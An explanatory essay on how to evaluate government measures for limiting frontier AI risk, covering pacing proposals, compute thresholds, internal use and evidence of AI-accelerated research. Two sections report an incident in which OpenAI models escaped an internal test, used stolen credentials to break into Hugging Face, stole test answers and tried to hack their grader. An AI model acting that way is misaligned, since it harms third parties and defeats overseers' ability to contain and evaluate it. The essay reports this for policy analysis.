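# How to evaluate government measures for limiting risks from frontier AI development

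## What is being judged, and by which tests

Frontier AI development is the research, training and testing that a small number of companies do to produce the most capable AI models. A "measure" is any law, rule, tax, subsidy, limit, spending programme or international agreement that a government uses to try to limit the risks of this work. Measures range from mild ones, such as a duty to publish a safety plan, to ones that would change what the industry can do, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use for research. Judging a measure requires knowing how companies make these models, where in the process the risks arise, and what a good measure would have to achieve.

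### How companies make and use a frontier model

Development starts with research. Staff at a frontier developer (a company building models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) propose changes to the training method or data and run experiments to see which ones help. These experiments use a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that final training runs took only a small share of the computing budget for research and development at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

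Training turns the results of research into a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, known as weights, when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Anyone who copies the finished weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model.

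Internal use comes next, when the company runs the model on its own premises before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for about six months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The paper also counts as internal use any in-house version of a released model that has extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

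Release is the stage the public sees. Most frontier developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, which is called external inference. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight" and means it can't be recalled. The stages overlap, and developers keep changing a model long after its release.

### Why some risks come before release

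A model can do harm before it is released to customers. Delaney and colleagues give three reasons to worry about internal use: the model often has access to the company's training systems, security controls and weights, few outsiders have examined it, and it is usually more capable than anything on sale to the public. The model itself may act against its developers' intentions, or an employee may misuse or steal it. Either could lead to sabotaged research, a serious cyber or biological attack, or someone with no interest in safeguards obtaining a copy of the weights.

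Testing a model just before release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports an example that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an internal test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test they were sitting. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. A rule about what companies may sell would not have covered the unreleased system.

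Existing law covers internal deployment to some extent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases one could read "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, go further by requiring developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither sets a minimum standard for the plan.

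The internal use that worries people most is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, drawing on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It includes scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding which ideas deserve computing power, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs, keeping experiments running and building datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. AI research is fully automated when AI systems drive the whole process.

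Toner and colleagues describe two ways that automating AI research raises risk. People understand and control less of the research, because AI does more of it and leaves less for humans to read and check. People also have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Both effects would appear first inside companies, so research could accelerate greatly in secret until its products began to affect the outside world. The workshop's participants disagreed about how likely this was. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or a slower rise that levels off early. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement, because each camp would interpret it according to its own assumptions. Governments therefore have to choose measures without knowing which camp is right.

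### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need the option to gain time. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development once AI does much of that development itself. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. An early version had 1,171 signatories, and the number soon passed 1,300.

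The signatories turned to government because competition puts each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone held back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

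The letter contains no request that anyone slow down now, and supporters who agreed on the need for tools could still disagree about when, or whether, to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories "don't want a pause". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment beside his signature that the world must coordinate to slow the race.

That left open what the tools would be. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP) think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) identified three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. They thought the first claim had empirical support and the other two rested more on qualitative argument. They also called "pacing"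 vague and proposed a definition in which government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research and into either wider use of existing AI or work on safety and society's defences.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" differently, to mean moderating when AIs above a set capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Delaying a capability level and shifting resources away from an activity require different laws. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed the letter and wanted mandatory rules. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly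 (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. Within six weeks, the argument had moved from whether to worry to which instrument to use, and "pacing" could mean a federal programme, a binding law or a pact between competitors.

### Five criteria from the Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress report of August 2026 contains the most compact standard so far for choosing among such instruments. It has five criteria:

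1. A measure should target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms.
2. It should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
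5. It should not set up a new regulatory apparatus with a high likelihood of misuse, for instance through the concentration of power within a few companies.

Fist and colleagues wrote these criteria for preparatory steps. Their 23 recommendations include a larger budget for CAISI, the US government's body for testing advanced AI, and research on ways to verify international agreements. None is a cap on research, a tax or a licensing scheme. The criteria are still useful for stronger measures, because the same worries apply even more to them. But a hard cap on research will nearly always do badly on the third criterion, since it does a lot of harm if the danger was never real. For such measures, evaluators have to weigh a bad mark against the benefits rather than treat it as an automatic reason for rejection.

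### Two changes to the list

The five criteria leave out effectiveness. Suppose a law required every frontier developer to post an annual statement that it takes safety seriously. The law would apply only to frontier development, slow nobody's use of AI, take an afternoon to comply with, treat careful and careless companies alike and need no new agency. It would seem to meet all five criteria, yet it would achieve nothing. Fist and colleagues presumably took it for granted that a measure should work, but a test of other people's proposals has to include effectiveness explicitly.

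The criterion on misuse should also be divided, because it combines misuse of authority with concentration of power, and either can occur without the other. An official might hold up approval for a company whose owner has criticised the government, which would be misuse even if the market stayed as competitive as before. By contrast, an honest agency might enforce a sensible rule whose fixed costs only the three largest companies can bear, which would concentrate power without anyone abusing it. The remedies can conflict, since detailed rules leave officials less discretion but add to the paperwork that small firms find hardest to afford. Officials have already used wide discretion. Nolan reported that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration restricted and selectively released frontier models with few rules or transparency, and Anthropic had to suspend two of its models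 for several weeks.

With these changes there are seven tests: effectiveness, targeting, diffusion (the spread of existing AI into ordinary use), cost, fairness to cautious actors, resistance to misuse, and effect on the concentration of power.

### A lawyers' list for comparison

In March 2026, before the letter, Curl and Rozenshtein set out seven factors of their own in *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). They ask whether a measure prevents harm or responds to it, and whether it strengthens defenders or weakens attackers. They also consider its effect on the concentration of power and how blunt it is, since a rule about chips affects medical research as well as weapons work. The last three factors are whether anyone can enforce the measure, whether it puts the duty on the party who can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and whether regulation is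 the right tool at all.

| Test | Fist and colleagues | Curl and Rozenshtein |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Taken for granted | Enforceability; whether regulation is the right tool |
| Targeting | Own criterion | Bluntness |
| Diffusion | Own criterion | In passing, as lost benefits |
| Cost if the risk is small | Own criterion | In passing, as the danger of overbroad rules |
| Fairness to cautious actors | Own criterion | In passing, under enforcement |
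| Misuse of authority | Own criterion | In passing, as regulatory capture |
| Concentration of power | An example of misuse | Own factor |

Curl and Rozenshtein's list is strongest on enforcement, where IFP's is weakest. They observe that a measure nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens those who comply while others ignore it. They do not separately consider how a measure would turn out if the feared risk never appeared, which matters a good deal when experts disagree as widely as they do about automated research. They also consider only harms from using AI, not harms from creating it. Internal use blurs that distinction, since a developer that has a model do AI research is using one system to create another.

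Three of Curl and Rozenshtein's factors have no counterpart among the seven tests: prevention or response, defence or offence, and the cheapest avoider. A drafter makes these choices when designing a measure, and the tests apply to the resulting measure. For example, Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention over response where harm is fast or hard to reverse, but prevention is not better in general.

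### The menu of measures

Most proposals belong to one of eight types, or combine several:

- **Disclosure:** developers must tell the public or the government about their models, risks and accidents.
- **Auditing:** outsiders check whether what developers report is true and whether their safeguards work.
- **Approval before release:** a developer needs an authority's permission before it offers a model to others.
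- **Liability:** developers pay for the harm their models cause.
- **Limits on research:** the state caps the computing power for AI research, or restricts certain kinds of it.
- **Taxes:** a charge makes risky research dearer than other uses of the same chips.
- **Export controls:** the state restricts foreign sales of advanced chips or of the machines that make them.
- **Spending on defences:** public money goes into cybersecurity, disease surveillance and the like, so that a dangerous capability does less damage.

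### The order of the tests

Effectiveness is the first test because most of the others assess a measure's downsides, which aren't worth assessing if the measure doesn't reduce risk. Targeting is second because it determines many of those downsides. A restriction on all advanced chips will affect hospitals and software firms as well as research laboratories, while a restriction on a particular kind of internal research may hardly affect the hospitals and software firms.

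The diffusion and cost tests then estimate the losses to people who could be using AI today and the losses in a future where the danger never arrives. Fairness to cautious actors concerns who bears these losses, so it has to be judged after their size is known. The result can also require reassessing effectiveness, because dangerous work may move to careless countries if only careful ones bear the burden.

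The tests for misuse and concentration of power come last because they depend on details that drafters often change after the earlier tests. Suppose a disclosure law looks too weak, so its drafters add inspectors with the right to enter a company and demand documents. The law may now work, but officials could abuse the new power, and small companies may not be able to handle the added burden.

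## Would the measure reduce the risk?

To judge whether a measure works, an evaluator can list each event that must happen for the activity it governs to lead to the harm it is meant to prevent, then identify which of these events the measure makes less likely. If there are none, the measure fails the test.

### The path from activity to harm

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, is a useful case because the whole path is known. The Institute for Progress reports that many copies of the models worked together, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked several outside services. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the copies attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small,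 but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, but such an attack would follow the same path as the July incident.

| Step | What happened | Measures that could act here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI built models that could break into computer systems and would cheat on a test | Limits or taxes on research |
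| Internal use | Staff ran many copies in an internal test | Rules on internal use; embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's) |
| Escape | The copies got out of the test environment | Minimum standards for containment, with audits |
| Intrusion | The copies entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials | Public spending on cyber defence |
| Response | Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it | A duty to report incidents quickly |

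The Institute for Progress describes the models as unreleased, while Nolan says only one of the two was. Either way, OpenAI was running them in its own test, so the table leaves out approval before release.

Release rules can still help, because the same harm can come about in several ways and each measure affects only some of them. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack over some period is 10%, with six percentage points coming from criminals who use released models and four from models that escape during internal use. A release rule that stops half of the criminal cases lowers the total to 7%, while a containment rule that stops half of the escapes lowers it to 8%. With these invented numbers the release rule is better, even though it would have made no difference in July. If the two shares were reversed, the containment rule would be better. Nobody has good figures for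 the real shares, but even rough guesses show what someone has to believe to support a measure.

Automated AI research could lead to the loss of human understanding that Toner and colleagues describe, and it could also bring a dangerous model sooner. The Institute for Progress cites Claude Mythos, which was markedly better at hacking than earlier models, as an example of a sudden advance. If advances that large came every week, defenders would have little time to fix one set of weaknesses before a new model found the next. This concern deserves more weight if automation is already speeding up AI progress.

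### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October, and did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

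METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining results from many benchmarks. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

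Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The scores also come largely from tasks with clear right answers, so they may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

Anthropic's faster progress may instead be due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows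 only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

This speedup came too early for AI researchers to have caused it. In a comment on METR's report in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company had one speedup from the same cause, and Anthropic's came later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that they also fitted a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

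METR accepts in its report that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, so the rival explanation remains possible. If Anthropic has only adopted a better training method, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should bend upwards again, and so should other companies' lines. As of August 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, Epoch's independent index showed no recent speedup.

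A second body of evidence concerns pretraining, the first phase of training. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this quantity as a shared yardstick for developers and a basis for safety standards. For a text of N pieces, the measure is

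log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(piece | everything before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Better prediction means a lower number.

OpenAI released log-perplexity figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward.

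The steep line may have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with computing power it had not been able to use well before. The flat part of the record fits this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He also notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

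Even an accurate loss curve ("loss" is another name for this measure) leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) when he published Anthropic's own curve in December. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Those scores appear to be on Epoch's scale, and if so, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

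In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, when loss broke its trend but the capability indices did not. To explain this, METR staff suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The cause of the acceleration is disputed, and it affects what a measure would achieve. Take a ban on using AI for AI research at a company that is improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If METR's guess is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the ban would reduce the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. If the cause was a new training method, the pace would stay near 1.9 times the old rate. Developers could respond to a limit on loss by getting more out of reinforcement learning, a problem that Lorica says Anthropic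 has raised. The evidence justifies preparing for a speedup caused by AI, but it doesn't justify assuming that restricting automated research would undo the acceleration seen so far.

### Critical windows and overhang

A measure that does slow progress has to slow it at the right time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, June 2026) argues that preparation is most valuable in a "critical window", a range of capability just below the dangerous level. In this window, researchers can experiment on systems that closely resemble dangerous ones, and they have capable AI to help them. Months gained much earlier are less valuable because there is less to study.

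A short pause that ends before the window may therefore add no time inside it. Suppose a government forbids large training runs for six months. Developers then reach the window six months late but pass through it as fast as they would have anyway. Chips and methods also keep improving during the pause, and this stored-up progress is called an overhang. When the pause ends, the same budget buys a more capable model than before, so developers make up part of the lost time. If they do so inside the window, the pause has shortened it.

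In an invented example, the window is 12 months away and takes 6 months to cross, so without a pause the danger arrives in month 18. If a six-month pause starts now and the overhang then makes progress 20% faster, developers reach the window in month 16 and cross it in 5 months, so the danger arrives in month 21. The pause adds four months before the window and removes one inside it. That is a good trade if the four added months are worth more than the one lost.

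Calero's conclusion therefore depends on late months being worth much more than early ones. Amodei supports this view, saying that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive or attack in any serious way, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But some early work keeps its value. The AI Futures Project notes that pacing early sets a precedent and teaches officials how to do it. A government that waits for the right moment may also change its mind, or agree that it has come only after developers have passed more dangerous milestones.

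The argument also requires that an overhang builds up and is released. OpenAI's recent history may be an example. If gw is right, research that the company could not use for two years produced a burst of progress within about six months of the company solving the problem that had held it up. That is the rebound Calero describes, although no government had imposed the delay. Calero also gives reasons why the effect might be smaller elsewhere. A restriction lasting several years would reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement, and the industry is already short of computing power. The effect also depends on what the measure restricts, since a pause in training leaves researchers free to improve their methods, while a limit on research slows that too.

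Finally, someone has to know roughly where the window is, which is hard even with inside information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a developer and its reviewer can differ about whether a warning threshold has been crossed, a government that waits until it is sure it is in the window may miss much of it.

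Calero proposes a slowdown that starts before the window, lasts throughout it and can be tightened or relaxed as evidence comes in. He accepts that a complete pause could still be right if harm appears abruptly at some level of capability, if there are no good warning signs, if preparation gets little easier as the danger approaches, or if preparation takes so long that only a full stop gives enough time. His argument against a short early pause is sound where the overhang is large and early work is worth little, but neither condition holds everywhere.

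### How much time a slower pace gains

Slowing down inside the window gains time only until another developer crosses it. Suppose the leading developer would cross the window in 6 months at full speed, and a rival 8 months behind is not subject to the measure. If the leader enters the window in month 0, the rival will reach the dangerous level in month 14, whatever the leader does.

If the leading developer is 6 months from a dangerous capability, slowing it to half speed means it takes 12 months, a delay of 6. At one-third speed it would take 18 months, but a rival that is 8 months behind and not slowed would get there in month 14, so the delay is only 8 months. If the rival were only 3 months behind, the danger would arrive in month 9 at either speed.

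| Leader's speed | Leader's time to cross | Gain if the rival is 8 months behind | Gain if the rival is 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 months | none | none |
| Half | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| One-third | 18 months | 8 months | 3 months |

In general, the gain equals the extra time the leader takes or the rival's lag, whichever is smaller. The slowest useful speed is therefore 6/14 of full speed, or about 43%, with an 8-month lag, and 6/9, or about 67%, with a 3-month lag. Going slower adds nothing to the gain and lets the rival overtake. At one-third speed, a rival 8 months behind overtakes in month 12, while both developers are still in the window.

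The same arithmetic gives another reason to worry about slowing down early. If the leader had also run at half speed through the six months' worth of progress just before the window, it would have entered the window only 2 months ahead of the rival. Half speed inside the window would then gain 2 months instead of 6, because the early slowdown would have used up most of the lead.

These calculations assume that the rival keeps up its full speed whatever the leader does. The AI Futures Project doubts this for China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, so a slower American frontier would slow them too and lengthen the lag. Better security would also lengthen the lag, because a rival that can steal the leader's latest model has almost no lag. The calculations also assume that the danger begins when the first developer crosses the threshold, whoever that is, which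 is reasonable for a model that might escape its developer's control. "Rival" here means the nearest capable developer outside the measure. A voluntary promise by one company leaves its domestic competitors as rivals, a national law leaves foreign ones, and an international agreement that covers everyone near the frontier removes the limit.

### A six-week delay may gain days

Delaying one step of AI development can delay dangerous capabilities by much less time. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would hold back the pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks while its research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay.

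The figure is so low because research did not stop. Staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, so the delayed run will presumably start from a better recipe than it would have had in November. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. But even ten times the figure would be less than a month.

Restricting the research itself has a larger effect in the same model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's team estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is testing, would delay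 the same milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively, if it remained in force throughout. The later milestone is delayed more because each new model arrives late, which further delays its use in developing the next one.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both sets of figures come from the same model, their agreement does not independently confirm them.

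The value of gaining four months depends on how much time the safety work needs. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Four months might therefore be a useful contribution on Amodei's view but a minor one on Lifland's. Supporters of any slowdown should say how much safety work they think is left and how long it would take.

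### Using the time

Time gained by slowing AI development reduces risk only if people use it to make AI safer. Amodei used to object to a pause by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" He now answers that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models about how training goes right or wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that companies would use the time this way. A company that slows one training run could spend the weeks on safety research or on preparing a bigger run.

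Calero warns that staying in the critical window without doing useful work could be worse than moving on, because it gives thieves more time to steal a model's weights and other developers more time to reach the same capabilities. More groups can then end up with a nearly dangerous model, while defences are no better than before.

Extra effort can also substitute for extra time. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research during a six-month window. Halving the speed of development would extend the window to 12 months and double the amount of safety research. Keeping full speed but raising the share to 15% would triple it. This assumes that three times the computing power produces three times the useful research, which is optimistic. Some tasks also take time whatever the budget, such as testing and installing a security update at a hospital or debating a bill in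 a legislature.

A proposal to slow development should specify what work the delay is meant to allow and who will pay for it. It should also leave researchers able to do that work. If a pause denies safety researchers access to the advanced models they need to study, the extra time will be worth much less.

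## Does the measure reach the dangerous activity and little else?

A measure can err by covering harmless activity, which burdens the people doing it and takes up officials' time, or by missing dangerous activity. Most frontier AI laws apply above a threshold in some quantity, such as computing power or spending. The choice of threshold largely determines how often each error occurs.

### Counting the two errors

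Suppose a country has 40 AI developers, and 5 of them do the risky work. One draft law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It covers 12 developers, including 4 of the 5 doing risky work. A second draft applies to anyone who spends more than a set amount on AI research. It covers 6, including all 5 doing risky work.

| | Training-compute threshold | Research-spending threshold |
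|---|---|---|
| Harmless developers covered | 8 of 35 (23%) | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Risky developers missed | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Harmless share of those covered | 8 of 12 (67%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The last row matters most to an agency with few inspectors. Although the measure covers only 23% of harmless developers, they make up two-thirds of the companies on the agency's list.

The spending threshold makes fewer errors of both kinds here, so the choice is easy. More often, a drafter can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose a lower compute threshold would cover the fifth risky developer along with ten more harmless ones. If the law only requires a report that costs $1 million, the ten harmless developers pay $10 million in total. If the law instead caps research, and the cap costs each company $500 million, their total cost is $5 billion. A threshold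 that suits a disclosure law may therefore be far too low for a research cap.

The 20% miss rate may also understate the problem. If the fifth developer can hire the staff and take over the projects that the other four have to give up, the law will move some of the risky work instead of stopping it.

A law that covers exactly the right companies can still restrict more than the dangerous activity. The five risky developers also serve customers, build ordinary products and do safety research, and a law that restricts all of their chips would limit that work too.

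### What a threshold can measure

Lawmakers have five main candidates for a threshold, and each is a proxy for something they would rather measure directly.

| Threshold | What it stands in for | Who can measure it | How a developer could game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The capability of one model | The developer, with checks against chip and cloud records | Leave out failed runs, or models that helped train the final one | Quickly, as the same capability takes less training |
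| Total research compute | The scale of a company's research | The developer and its cloud suppliers | Record research as customer service | More slowly, though budgets keep growing |
| Spending or revenue | A company's resources | Accountants and tax authorities | Split the company or move costs around | Slowly, with rising budgets and prices |
| Measured capability | The danger itself | A few expert testers | Test weakly or not at all | The level holds, but tests become too easy |
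| Use of AI in AI research | Faster progress and less human understanding | People inside the company | Keep a human nominally in charge | Quickly, as working habits change |

Training compute is a popular basis for legal thresholds because developers have to reserve chips well before training a large model, so they can tell in advance whether the law will apply. But final training runs take only a small share of the research computing budget at the companies that Epoch AI examined. A training threshold therefore leaves out most of the experiments, which is a serious gap if the worry is automated AI research.

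Total research compute would close that gap. A company that uses AI systems to automate its research needs chips to run them, so its research compute should rise as automation increases. But the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, and an outsider would need detailed job records to tell these uses apart.

Spending and revenue are both easy to audit. Spending on AI research indicates how much a company can attempt, but revenue measures sales, which have little to do with danger. For example, a laboratory that raised $5 billion and used its models only internally could have no revenue.

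Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about. However, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. It adds that developers have a reason not to look for such properties if a law applies only once they find one. Governments could do the testing themselves, but few have the staff. The European Union's model-evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers over AI companies were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

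A threshold based on the use of AI in AI research would fit the Institute for Progress's definition of pacing, but it is the hardest threshold to measure. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR was unsure how much AI had contributed, and a company facing a costly rule would contest such a figure in court. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case in which a regulated model discovers a better model design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the compute threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the rule covers the second model, and whether the answer changes if humans did half the work.

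### The thresholds in four legal texts

The three laws and one bill that matter most here all base their scope first on training compute, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). The American ones also use company size.

| Text | Training compute | Company size | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or equivalent capability | None | European Commission, up or down |
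| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Legislature, with yearly official advice |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending; upper tier, above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A Commerce Department official, upward only |

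The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Under European Commission guidelines, a model that generates text, speech, images or video generally counts as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations. Under the Act's *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

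AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, sets the compute threshold ten times higher. The total includes compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold has some duties, but most duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. New York originally planned to use a training cost threshold of $100 million as its second test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's definitions instead. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

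Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte said that tying coverage to research spending spares startups, which is true only of the two upper tiers. The bottom tier depends on compute alone, so a startup that trains a big enough model would still have to publish reports on it.

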